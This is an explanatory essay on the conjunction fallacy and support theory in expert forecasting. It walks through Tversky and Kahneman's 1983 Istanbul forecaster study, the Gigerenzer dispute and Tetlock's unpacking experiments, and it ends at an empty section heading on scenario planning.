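# The conjunction fallacy in expert forecasts and scenario judgments

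## What did forecasters get wrong in the 1983 experiments?

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone. For example, someone might think that a drought and a famine next year are more likely than a famine next year, even though every year with both is a year with a famine. The mistake matters in forecasting because forecasters often work with scenarios, which are stories about how certain causes lead to an outcome. Each added cause makes the story more specific, which can lower its probability but never raise it.

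*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) presents extensive evidence of the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Amos Tversky, of Stanford University, and Daniel Kahneman, of the University of British Columbia, tested more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems about personality sketches, medical cases, tennis, dice and crimes. Less than two pages of the article cover forecasts of world events, but they include a test of professional forecasters.

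### The conjunction rule

Suppose next year could go 100 equally likely ways, and two countries break off diplomatic relations in 20 of them. One of the two countries might also invade a neighbour in 12 of those 20 futures, in none, or in all of them. A break and an invasion can't both happen in more than 20 futures, because every future with both is one of the 20 with a break.

If A is the invasion and B is the break, this is the conjunction rule: P(A and B) ≤ P(B). The rule also follows from how probabilities multiply, because P(A and B) equals P(B) times the probability of A given B, which cannot exceed 1. In the example with 12 futures, P(A and B) is 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12.

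The conjunction rule applies whether or not the two events are related, and it applies to anyone's probabilities, however odd. This makes it useful for studying forecasts of one-off events, which usually have no correct figure to check an answer against. Two analysts with different information can give the same event 2% and 30% without either making a mistake in logic, but the laws of probability limit how two judgments from the same analyst can relate. Psychologists call agreement with those laws coherence, which is a weaker requirement than accuracy because a coherent forecaster can still be badly wrong about the world.

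### Two ways to test it

The best-known case is a judgment about a person, not a forecast. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which breaks the conjunction rule.

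Those students saw both statements side by side, which makes this a within-person test. A person who judges the detailed version more likely than the plain event contradicts himself or herself. In a between-group test, one group judges the plain event, another judges the detailed scenario, and the experimenter compares their answers. If the groups are alike, they should hold roughly the same beliefs, so the detailed scenario should not be rated more likely than the plain event.

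Tversky and Kahneman used the word "fallacy" only for violations by people who compared both statements directly. When separate groups judged the statements, they called the violation a "conjunction error". They had expected the two tests to give different results, because even an untrained person who sees both statements ought to notice that one repeats the other and apply the conjunction rule. But for Linda and another character, Bill, the rankings were much the same in both tests. Wong, Cheng and Feldman later repeated the between-group test in a preregistered study with 1,032 participants and found the effect for Linda again.

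The forecasting studies were all between-group tests. Tversky and Kahneman reasonably thought this design was more realistic. An analyst assessing a possible diplomatic crisis normally gets one description of it, and isn't asked to compare the probability of the plain event with that of the more detailed scenario.

### The Istanbul forecasters

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman put their questions to 115 people attending a conference in Istanbul, the Second International Congress on Forecasting. The majority worked as analysts for companies, universities or research institutes. Forecasting and planning were part of their jobs, and many had already worked with scenarios.

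One group estimated the probability of "a complete suspension of diplomatic relations" between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of "a Russian invasion of Poland, and a complete suspension of diplomatic relations" between the two superpowers in the same year. The second question joins the two events only with "and", leaving the reader to infer that the invasion would lead to the break.

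Everyone answered on the same nine-point scale: less than 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, and 50% or more. Tversky and Kahneman summed up each group by its geometric mean, an average that multiplies the answers together and takes a root, so that a few high answers pull it up less than they would an ordinary average. (The geometric mean of 0.1% and 10% is 1%; the ordinary mean is about 5%.)

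Both groups thought the events very unlikely. The geometric mean of the first group's probability estimates for a suspension of relations was 0.14%, while the second group's mean for both an invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations was 0.47%. A difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, according to a Mann-Whitney test, which compares two groups by the rank order of their answers.

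The oil question followed the same pattern. The geometric mean estimate was 0.22% for a 30% drop in American oil consumption in 1983, and 0.36% for the same drop together with a dramatic increase in oil prices. The gap was smaller but again statistically significant. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that it was smaller because anyone who imagines such a steep fall in consumption will think of a price rise unprompted. That guess is part of their broader explanation of why a plausible cause raises an estimate, which some critics dispute.

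### The students and the flood

Tversky and Kahneman put the flood question to 245 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, not to the forecasters. The students answered in April 1982, three months before the congress. They had no background in statistics and used the same nine-point scale.

Half of the students estimated the probability of "a massive flood somewhere in North America in 1983" that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated the probability of "an earthquake in California sometime in 1983, causing a flood" with the same death toll. The first group's geometric mean was 2.2% and the second group's was 3.1%. The second description states the cause outright and restricts the event to one state and one kind of flood, yet its estimate was significantly higher. The students' answers to the other forecasting problems showed the same pattern.

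### How large was the error?

The simplest measure is the ratio of the two estimates. For the diplomatic questions, this is 0.47 for the scenario divided by 0.14 for the plain event, or about 3.4. To make the estimates consistent, someone would have to multiply the one for the plain event by 3.4, divide the one for the scenario by 3.4, or move both to a value in between.

The smallest possible correction makes the two probabilities equal, which is lenient. They can be equal only if the United States and the Soviet Union would never suspend relations in 1983 unless the Soviet Union also invaded Poland. Nobody believed that, since a clash in the Middle East or a crisis over Berlin might also have led to a suspension. If half of all suspensions would come without an invasion, a suspension, with or without an invasion, must be twice as probable as the scenario that includes both. A forecaster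 who kept 0.47% for that scenario would then have to give a suspension 0.94%, which is 6.7 times the first group's estimate of 0.14%.

Tversky and Kahneman did this two-step calculation for a different problem, about words. One group estimated how many seven-letter words in a few pages of a novel end in "-ing", and another estimated how many have "n" as their sixth letter. The first group's estimates were about three times as high, although every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. The correction must therefore be at least threefold, and sixfold if only half of the words with that "n" end in "-ing". In general, the correction is the ratio of the two estimates divided by the share of outcomes that include the added detail.

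The table applies the same arithmetic to all three forecasts.

| Outcome | Who judged it | Plain event | Detailed scenario | Least correction | Correction if half of such outcomes come without the added detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US-Soviet relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% | 3.4 times | 6.7 times |
| 30% drop in US oil consumption | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% | 1.6 times | 3.3 times |
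| Flood that drowns more than 1,000 | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |

The assumption of one half suits some rows better than others. Americans probably wouldn't burn 30% less oil within a year without a jump in prices, so the true correction for the oil question may be close to the minimum. The correction for the flood question may be far above the minimum, because hurricanes, swollen rivers and burst dams can also drown people anywhere on the continent. If a California earthquake would account for one such flood in ten, the students' estimates were off by a factor of 14. The flood question may therefore have the largest inconsistency, even though the gap between its averages is the smallest.

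### How much weight the averages can bear

These factors look more precise than they are. The scale had no box between 0.1% and 0.5%, so no forecaster can have answered 0.14% or 0.47%. Both figures are averages, and they differ by less than one step on the scale. That difference could mean that many forecasters moved up one box or that a minority moved up several.

The bottom box, "less than 0.01%", is also a problem because it covers both one chance in eleven thousand and one chance in a billion. A geometric mean requires a specific number for each answer, and the article does not state which number was used for that box. A different number would have changed the averages and therefore the factor of 3.4. The Mann-Whitney test avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the answers, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

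Estimates of very low probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a survey of 912 college graduates, part of the project behind *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, the researchers showed people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for a "1-in-X" chance instead. The median was 1 in 15 million. Professional forecasters may be more consistent than the public, but it would still be rash to assume that the Istanbul analysts had 0.14% firmly in mind. Both groups used the same scale, though, so a distortion that affected them equally would not favour the scenario.

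Whether the gap matters depends on how the forecasts are used. It is a third of a percentage point, and a planner who ignores anything below 1% would ignore both events. An insurer pricing the risk from these estimates would charge more than three times as much to cover the narrower event. The outcome doesn't show which group was more accurate, because neither event happened in 1983 and each group had given its event less than a 1% chance. The forecasters may have underestimated the chance of the plain event, overestimated the chance of the scenario, or both.

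Comparing separate groups can also mislead. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, had people rate how large a single number was on a slider without figures. Those who saw −2 rated it higher, on average, than other people rated 2. Presumably none of them believed that −2 is the larger number. More likely, people who saw −2 compared it with other negative numbers, while those who saw 2 mostly did not. Separate groups can therefore look inconsistent when no individual is. This problem is less serious for the Istanbul figures, because a percentage has a more definite meaning than "very very large", the label at the top of that slider. But a forecaster who ticks 0.1% may mean little more than "very unlikely", and the two groups may have judged that by different standards.

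For the same reason, the Istanbul result gives no error rate. Tversky and Kahneman did not test how many of the 115 forecasters would have rated the scenario as more probable than the plain event if they had seen both. Error rates in their other groups differed widely. Practising physicians, who ranked symptoms by probability, broke the conjunction rule in 91% of direct comparisons on average. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% broke it in a plainly worded version of the Linda problem. The forecasters' rate could have been near either figure. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that they had designed their problems to bring out the error, so even a firm rate for these questions would not be a rate for forecasts in general.

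## Why does a stated cause make an outcome seem likelier, and is that an error?

The Istanbul forecasters rated a break in relations as more probable when the question also mentioned an invasion of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to causal thinking. Someone who reads about an invasion and a break naturally considers how likely the first would be to cause the second. This is a conditional probability, the chance of a break given an invasion, and it may well be high. But the forecasters who read about the invasion were asked for the chance that both would happen, which is usually much smaller. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that the conditional estimate acts as an anchor, a figure or impression that pulls a later judgment towards it, often without the person noticing.

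Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion a 1% chance and thinks a break in diplomatic relations would follow half the time. The probability of both is then 0.5%. But with "half the time" still in mind, the forecaster may find 0.5% too low and tick 1% or 2% instead. A colleague who reads only about a break doesn't have "half the time" in mind.

In a causal scenario, the added detail is tied to the outcome. Linda's feminism, by contrast, fits the description of her but has nothing to do with working in a bank. When Tversky and Kahneman dropped the description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

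### Heart attacks and a murder

To test the causal account, Tversky and Kahneman told 115 undergraduates about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey of men in British Columbia. They asked each student which of two statements was more probable: that Mr F. had had one or more heart attacks, or that he had had one or more heart attacks and was over 55. Of the students, 58% wrongly chose the second.

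When another 90 people saw a version in which the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., the error rate fell to 29%. Mr G. is as likely to be over 55 as Mr F., so the change removed the link between the two parts without altering the probability of either. If people had averaged the two probabilities, so that a common attribute raised the estimate for a rare one, the change should have made no difference. The link between age and heart attacks therefore seems to have produced about half of the original errors. Something else must explain the rest, and Tversky and Kahneman accepted that averaging may cause some of them.

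If causal links produce the error, stronger links should produce more of it. Crisp-Bright and Feeney (2009), in *Causal conjunction fallacies*, found that error rates were highest for strongly related events, lower for weakly related ones and lowest for unrelated ones. Giving people something to memorise at the same time raised the error rate for strongly related events but not for weakly related ones. The researchers concluded that resisting a strong causal link takes mental effort.

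A stated motive can also make an outcome seem likelier. Tversky and Kahneman described John P., a meek importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and had 171 students rank four possible findings from most to least probable. For half the students, one finding was that he had killed an employee; for the other half, it was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". The mean rank of this finding was 3.17 without the motive and 2.90 with it, where 1 is the most probable. That shift is small, but the share of students who thought the killing more probable than John P. being a drug addict was 23% without the motive and 50% with it.

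From this and similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that a motive or cause tends to raise the judged probability of an act when it explains the act reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself, and isn't something people would think of unprompted. An invasion of Poland arguably met all three conditions in July 1982. It would have explained a break in relations between the superpowers, Poland had been under martial law since the previous December, and a question about those relations doesn't immediately bring Poland to mind. The third condition also fits Tversky and Kahneman's explanation of the smaller gap in the oil forecasts.

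### Did people answer a conditional question?

A simpler explanation is that people read "A and B" as "B, if A" and correctly answer that question instead. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with another version of the health survey. They asked 147 students what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had one. Of the students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second question, and their answers to it averaged 45%.

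A new group of 55 students answered the conditional question directly: among the men over 55, what percentage had had a heart attack? Their average was 59%, significantly higher than the 45% from the students who made the error. Those who made the error therefore had not all answered the conditional question in place of the one they were asked. The conditional percentage may instead have acted as an anchor, pulling their answers only part of the way toward it.

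However, if half of those students had answered the conditional question with 59% and the other half had given 31%, the group would also have averaged 45%. The check therefore shows that not everyone misread the question, but many people still could have.

### Was the second group simply better informed?

The Istanbul forecasters who judged the break alone had to think of possible causes themselves, while the other group was given one, an invasion of Poland. Anyone who hadn't considered an invasion would have had good reason to raise their estimate of a break when reminded of the possibility. Their estimate for an invasion and a break together might then exceed the one they would otherwise have given for a break from any cause.

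Suppose a traveller puts the chance of missing tomorrow's flight at 2%. A friend on the same flight is asked how likely it is that roadworks will make them miss it, remembers the closed lane near the airport, and answers 5%. The two answers are inconsistent, since missing the flight because of roadworks is only one way of missing it, but neither traveller has contradicted himself. The first would probably raise his estimate if someone mentioned the roadworks.

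Tversky and Kahneman described their flood result similarly, as the effect of a reminder that an earthquake could cause a flood. The two sides therefore agree on much of the psychology. If the reminder explains the whole gap, the first group overlooked a way the outcome could happen, which is a different mistake from thinking that an invasion and a break are more probable than a break. Their forecast was still poor, because a forecaster asked about a break for any reason should consider what might cause one.

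Tversky and Kahneman replied that judgments in real life rarely come side by side either, and that even an expert would find it hard to make sure that no special case of an event seems more probable than the event itself. This is a good reason to worry about the gap between the groups, but it doesn't show that any forecaster held contradictory beliefs.

### The dispute with Gigerenzer

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer disputed such results with Tversky and Kahneman through much of the 1990s. In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) first objected that many statisticians define probability as how often something happens over a long run of repetitions, so for them a single event has no probability. He cited the mathematician Richard von Mises, who said that probability theory had nothing to do with whether Germany would one day fight a war with Liberia. On that view,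 no answer to the Istanbul questions could break the laws of probability.

This defence excuses too much, at least for anyone who wants to use forecasts. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, pointed out that it would also excuse a person who assigned a 99% probability both to an event and to its not happening. They added that the conjunction rule rests on logic more than on any theory of probability, because whenever "A and B" is true, A is true as well. Peter Vranas, in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, interprets Gigerenzer as making a milder claim, that standards for judging single events may exist but researchers had assumed them without argument.

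In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) made a narrower point that is harder to dismiss. He argued that a between-group test can't reveal an internal inconsistency, because the effect depends on nobody seeing both descriptions. Kahneman and Tversky had already conceded that even if every estimate for the scenario were higher than every estimate for the plain event, nobody could say that a particular person had made the error. But they maintained that the result still showed a disposition to answer inconsistently, just as a drug trial can show that one drug works better than another although no patient has taken both.

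The comparison with a drug trial holds only in part. Random assignment lets a between-group test show that the wording raised the estimates, just as it lets a trial show that a drug helped. But no one concludes from a drug trial that the patients contradicted themselves. Calling the forecasters inconsistent assumes that they would have stood by both answers after seeing both questions, which nobody in Istanbul tested. In the slider experiment by Leong and colleagues, separate groups looked inconsistent although probably no individual was, so this assumption can't be taken for granted.

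Gigerenzer also complained that terms such as "anchoring" name an effect without specifying the mental steps behind it. This is a fair criticism of the causal account, which predicts that a plausible cause will raise an estimate but does not predict by how much. Kahneman and Tversky answered that the effect needs an explanation whether or not one calls it an error, and that Gigerenzer had offered no alternative.

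### Did people read the words differently?

In everyday English, "probable" can mean "plausible", and the word "and" has several uses. Gigerenzer cited studies of the Linda problem in which 10 to 20% of people seemed to read "and" as a conditional. Another 20 to 50% seemed to assume that "Linda is a bank teller" meant she was not a feminist. The second misreading can't explain the Istanbul result, because the forecasters who judged the plain event never saw the scenario, but a different reading of "and" might. "Friends and colleagues" usually means people who are one or the other, and a forecaster who read "a Russian invasion of Poland, and a complete suspension" as either event would have been right to give a higher probability.

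Tversky and Kahneman tested readings of this kind with a tennis problem. In October 1980, a few months after Björn Borg had won his fifth Wimbledon title, they asked 93 people to suppose that he would reach the 1981 final and to rank four outcomes by probability. "Borg will lose the first set" had a mean rank of 2.7, while "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" had a mean rank of 2.2. The second outcome includes only some of the matches in which he loses the first set, yet 72% ranked it as more probable, because winning the match fitted their picture of Borg in a way that losing a set did not.

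A separate group of 56 students looked at possible results of the match, written as strings of sets won and lost, and marked which of the four outcomes each result fit. Nearly all used the standard reading. They accepted "lose the first set but win the match" only when both parts were true, and they accepted "lose the first set" whether Borg went on to win or lose. This makes a general misunderstanding of the wording unlikely. The evidence isn't quite conclusive, because these students sorted results one at a time, and the people who ranked the outcomes may have read them more loosely.

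Bets avoid the word "probable". Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice turned up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the start, so it could never win unless the shorter one won too. Among those playing for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence, which looked more typical of a mostly green die. *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, by Sides, Osherson and colleagues, reports that bets with unambiguous wording produced the error as often as ordinary questions about probability. Errors were still frequent in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, where Bonini, Tentori and Osherson designed bets that discouraged people from reading the plain statement as ruling out the added detail.

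Wording does matter in some settings. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reports experiments that Hertwig and Kahneman designed together because they disagreed, with Mellers as referee. Separate groups estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted a description. When people judged one description on its own, the average was 21.4 for "bank tellers" and 30.4 for bank tellers "and" feminists. The clearer phrase "and are" lowered the second average to 21.8, which removed the effect. When people also ranked and estimated five unrelated descriptions, the effect appeared even with the clearer phrase.

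Ambiguity may therefore have added to the Istanbul gap, but it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The earthquake and murder scenarios both produced the effect, and neither used "and" to join its two parts. The earthquake scenario used "causing a flood", and the murder scenario introduced a motive with "to prevent".

Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, defend the judgment differently. They argue that people expect to learn from events, and so judge how surprising an outcome would be. Their measure of surprise doesn't obey the conjunction rule, and the effect shrank in their experiments when they reworded problems to leave less to learn. In 1983, Tversky and Kahneman had accepted that it is more surprising to hear that a champion lost the first set than that she lost the first set and won the match, but they pointed out that it would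 be absurd to bet on the less surprising result. Surprise may help explain why the error is tempting, but it can't justify a percentage that a planner or insurer will treat as a probability.

### Which estimate was wrong?

The gap between the Istanbul groups may have arisen because forecasters overlooked Poland and rated the plain event too low. Or they may have rated the scenario too high because the link between invasion and break impressed them. Tversky and Kahneman left both explanations open. Correcting the first error would take a longer search for causes and a higher estimate of a break, while correcting the second would take a lower estimate of the scenario.

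A third group of forecasters could help distinguish these explanations. They would separately estimate the chance of an invasion of Poland and the chance of a break in relations, with or without an invasion. If they put the chance of a break at 0.47% or more, instead of 0.14%, being reminded of Poland would be enough to explain the gap. If their estimate stayed near 0.14%, thinking about Poland would have made little difference, and the scenario's 0.47% would look too high.

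The invasion estimate would provide a second check, because the scenario can't be more probable than the invasion either. A fourth group could estimate the chance of a break if Russia did invade. If the third group put the chance of an invasion at 0.4% and the fourth put the chance of a break after an invasion at 50%, the implied probability of the scenario would be 0.2%, less than half of what the Istanbul forecasters gave it.

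Some existing results come close to this design. Tversky and Kahneman had separate groups rate statements about Linda on a nine-point scale. "Bank teller" averaged 3.3, "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" averaged 3.9, and the version that said she was a feminist averaged 4.5. Mentioning feminism without asserting it closed half the gap between the first and third averages, although the first two statements mean the same thing. Perhaps both diagnoses are partly right, though some people may have taken "whether or not" as a hint that she was a feminist.

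Other evidence is mixed on whether the effect comes from a high estimate for the scenario or a low one for the plain event. Tversky and Kahneman cited earlier studies in which people gave two events together a higher probability than their own estimates for the parts implied, which suggests that the estimate for the scenario is too high. In the joint experiments by Mellers and colleagues, however, the effect appeared because the estimate for the plain description fell. Adding the unrelated descriptions lowered the estimate for "bank tellers" from 21.4 to 14.3 and left the estimate for the clearly worded combination almost unchanged. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used students at different universities.

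Asking the third group about an invasion might set off the same causal thinking that inflates a scenario, and so push its estimate for a break too high as well. If its estimate were higher than the first group's, that would show that the first group's answer depended on what it happened to think of, which is the central idea of support theory, but not that the higher estimate was more accurate. Testing accuracy would take many forecasts of events whose outcomes are known.

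## What happened when Tetlock asked experts to unpack the possibilities?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent two decades collecting predictions from 284 people whose work included commenting or giving advice on politics and the economy. By 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong's *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007). In a few exercises, he also had experts split a broad possibility, such as the break-up of Canada, into specific ways it could happen, which psychologists call unpacking. Each expert judged a whole set of possibilities, so any inconsistency was within one person's judgments, whereas in Istanbul separate groups had judged the plain event and the detailed scenario.

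### How support theory works

In probability theory, an event has the same probability however people describe it. Amos Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people instead assign probabilities to descriptions of events. A description brings evidence to mind, and the strength of that evidence is the description's support, s. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total support, s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

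Imagine a bridge that should open in June, and a resident who wonders whether it will. The table gives made-up support for five descriptions.

| What the resident judges | Support | Support for everything else | Judged probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opens on time | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| It opens late, for any reason | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| It opens late because of bad weather | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| It opens late because of a strike | 2 | 8 | 20% |
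| It opens late for some other reason | 3 | 7 | 30% |

The first two answers total 100%, as they should. But the three kinds of lateness total 80%, twice the 40% for lateness in general. With the 60% for opening on time, the full set totals 140%. This is subadditivity, the tendency to judge a whole less probable than the sum of its parts.

It happens here because the resident doesn't think of a strike until a question mentions one. When the question is about the weather, "everything else" has a support of 7. When its parts are judged one at a time, their support adds up to 6 + 2 + 3 = 11.

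Real answers follow much the same pattern. Tversky and Koehler asked people about causes of death in the United States. The average estimates were 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. Other participants put natural causes as a whole at 58%. Well over 80% of American deaths are natural, so in this case the unpacked estimate was closer to the truth.

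Tversky and Koehler wanted to rule out the possibility that people take a specific question as a hint that the thing it mentions is common. They had participants take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Participants had no reason to treat that digit as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still totalled more than 100%.

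### How this relates to the conjunction fallacy

If someone rates one part as more likely than the whole, the parts must total more than the whole. If the resident gave 45% to lateness caused by bad weather and 40% to lateness for any reason, the parts would total at least 45%, because the other parts can't have probabilities below zero. The Istanbul averages fit this pattern, since they were higher for a break in relations alongside an invasion of Poland than for a break for any reason.

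The reverse does not hold. In the table, the kinds of lateness total twice the figure for lateness in general, but none of them exceeds 40%, so the resident has not committed the conjunction fallacy. A total above 100% means that some of the probabilities are wrong, but people can reach such a total without rating any detailed scenario above the plain event.

### The exercises on Canada and Japan

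Tetlock took his method from business consultants, who have executives imagine a wide range of futures and write a full story for each. The consultants say this reduces overconfidence. Tetlock had political experts work through scenarios for the Japanese economy and the possible break-up of Canada. He described the results in chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

The economist Bryan Caplan summarised that chapter on Econlib in January 2006. The experts' probabilities totalled about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average total for Canada was 158%. Caplan gives no total for Japan. He gives no sample size or spread for Canada, so the average could reflect a moderate excess among most of the experts or a very large one among a few.

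In one of the stories, Quebec secedes and the rest of Canada breaks up, with the Maritime provinces staying close to Ontario while Alberta explores closer ties with the United States. As the stories become more specific, Tetlock wrote, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". Support theory describes the same problem. An expert who is imagining what Alberta would do gives too little weight to outcomes that don't involve Alberta, including one in which Canada stays together.

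In a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte adds that more detail made the excess larger, and that imagining a scenario raised the probability experts gave it more if it involved change than if it kept things as they were. That makes sense if there are many ways for things to change, each with its own story, and few ways for them to stay the same.

### Did the exercises make forecasts less accurate?

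According to Caplan, the exercises raised the experts' probabilities for events that did not happen, and so made their forecasts worse. Part of such a loss arises because the probabilities add up to more than 1. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the sum of the squared gaps between each forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Suppose an expert's probabilities for n exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen, add up to 1 + e. Subtracting e/n from each probability lowers the score by e²/n, whichever outcome occurs.

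With five outcomes and a total of 158%, the improvement is 0.58² / 5, or about 0.07. This is small on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 0 and complete confidence in the wrong outcome scores 2. The excess alone reduces accuracy somewhat, but an expert could more than make up for it if the exercise revealed a real danger.

It is hard to tell from two countries whether the exercise made forecasts less accurate. Canada stayed together, which counts against experts who had raised their estimates of the chance of a break-up. Yet in October 1995 Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by only 50.6% to 49.4%, and a slightly different vote might have made the same forecasts look good. LeCompte describes the evidence that scenario exercises reduce accuracy as limited, which seems fair.

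### Why were foxes affected most?

Tetlock (2017), in the new edition of *Expert Political Judgment*, sorts experts into foxes and hedgehogs, names he borrowed from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Foxes draw on many ideas and adjust as events change, while hedgehogs interpret the world through the one big thing they know.

Foxes were generally the better forecasters, and they were more willing to change their minds. LeCompte reports that when events proved them wrong, foxes revised their views by 59% of the amount required by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, while hedgehogs revised theirs by 19%.

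The same openness hurt foxes in the scenario exercises. Caplan reports that the error was worst among foxes who specialised in the country concerned. Support theory suggests that this is because each scenario brings plenty of evidence to a specialist's mind. A specialist on Canada, for example, knows about Quebec's parties, Alberta's oil and the isolation of the Maritimes. A fox is willing to take that evidence seriously even when it doesn't fit a favourite theory, while a hedgehog with the same knowledge may dismiss the scenario before considering any of it. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, another summary of the book, reports that the foxes' scores fell, while the hedgehogs scoffed at scenarios that didn't suit their models and their scores stayed the same.

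Tschoegl and Armstrong offer a commercial reason for the hedgehogs' resistance. Clients consult several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes, as Tschoegl saw fund managers do during six years as an economist at a bank in Tokyo. A hedgehog who moves towards the consensus therefore becomes redundant. This may well explain how hedgehogs stay in business, but it's less clear why they would protect their market position in a psychologist's exercise.

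LeCompte reports that when Tetlock confronted the experts with their totals, hedgehogs tended to return to the probabilities they had given before the exercise, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had given after it.

An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose an expert first gives a united Canada 75% and a break-up 25%. After the exercise, the expert gives a united Canada 70% and four kinds of break-up 30%, 25%, 18% and 15%, for a total of 158%. The expert could make the forecast coherent by going back to the first answers, which put the chance of a break-up at 25%. The expert could also keep the new proportions by dividing each number by 1.58, which would make a break-up more likely than a united Canada, at 56% to 44%.

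### The missile crisis and the rise of the West

Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow ran similar experiments about past events and published them in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001). They measured each expert's need for closure, a preference for definite, simple explanations. Experts who score low on it resemble foxes, and those who score high resemble hedgehogs.

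In one experiment, 64 experts looked back at the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and judged how likely peaceful and more violent endings had been. Some judged the violent endings as a single possibility. Others separately judged six kinds of violent ending, which differed in whether the fighting spread beyond the Caribbean, how many casualties there were and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. In another experiment, experts judged how likely the West's rise to world dominance and the alternatives to it had been. In both experiments, the probabilities of the actual outcome and its alternatives should total 1.

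| Subject | Need for closure | Average total without unpacking | Average total with unpacking | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile crisis | Low | 1.12 | 1.38 | 0.26 |
| Missile crisis | High | 1.04 | 1.18 | 0.14 |
| Rise of the West | Low | 1.09 | 1.41 | 0.32 |
| Rise of the West | High | 1.03 | 1.21 | 0.18 |

Unpacking raised the total in every group, and by nearly twice as much among experts low in need for closure as among those high in it. The high group's total for the rise of the West was almost coherent before unpacking and 1.21 after, so a preference for simple explanations only partly protects against the effect.

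The response rate was 26%. Experts who enjoy "what if" questions were probably more willing to take part, and they may also be more easily swayed by them, so these averages might overstate the effect among historians and political scientists in general. The comparison between experts who unpacked and experts who didn't is more reliable, since both groups were volunteers.

### Can totals fall below 1?

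Even without unpacking, the totals in the table are slightly above 1. This doesn't quite fit support theory, which predicts a total of exactly 1 when people judge only two possibilities and one of them must be true.

Laura Macchi, Daniel Osherson and David Krantz found the opposite pattern in *A Note on Superadditive Probability Judgment* (1999). They asked questions about which most people know almost nothing. For example, they told participants that petrol and alcohol freeze at different temperatures. Some participants estimated the probability that petrol has the higher freezing point, and others estimated the probability that alcohol does. One of the two must be true, but the average answers totalled less than 1.

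People probably answered with a low number because they could think of almost no reason why petrol would have the higher freezing point, and they overlooked that they had just as little reason to favour alcohol. If so, totals depend partly on how much people know. Experts on the missile crisis can think of good reasons why it might have ended peacefully and good reasons why it might not, so they give high estimates for both.

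Unpacking can raise or lower an estimate, depending on which parts the question names. Someone who reads "natural causes" probably thinks of heart disease and cancer. A description that lists only rare diseases and then adds "or any other natural cause" may draw attention away from the common ones, and the estimate can fall even though the description covers the same deaths.

### Does unpacking distort judgment or correct it?

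At least one of the probabilities that add up to 1.38 must be too high, but we can't tell which from the total alone. As with the Istanbul forecasts, the original estimate for the whole may have been too low, or the later estimates for the parts too high.

Tetlock and Lebow's experts knew that the missile crisis had ended peacefully, so they were susceptible to hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate how predictable a known outcome was. An expert who gave all the violent endings together a low probability may have been showing this bias. Thinking about the ways a war could have started may have brought the estimate closer to what a well-informed person would have said in October 1962. President Kennedy later put the odds of war at "between one out of three and even", according to his adviser Theodore Sorensen. This was only a guess, but it suggests that a violent ending didn't look far-fetched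 at the time.

LeCompte reports that experts remembered their old forecasts as more accurate than they had been, and that exercises about the conditions at the time partly corrected these memories in both foxes and hedgehogs. This is the best evidence that such exercises can correct a bias, because researchers can check a remembered forecast against the original, whereas nobody can check how probable a war really was in 1962.

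It supports a fairly narrow conclusion, though, because those exercises took people back to what was known at the time. LeCompte notes that when experts imagined alternative histories instead, their totals again rose well above 100%, especially among foxes. An exercise could therefore get hedgehogs to admit that history might have gone differently, yet leave foxes with probabilities too inconsistent to use.

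The value of unpacking for forecasts therefore depends a lot on who does it. A hedgehog who gives a break-up of Canada no chance might benefit from considering how it could happen, but Tetlock's results suggest that hedgehogs are the least likely to change their estimates in response. Foxes are more influenced by the exercise but need it less.

### The case for scenario planning

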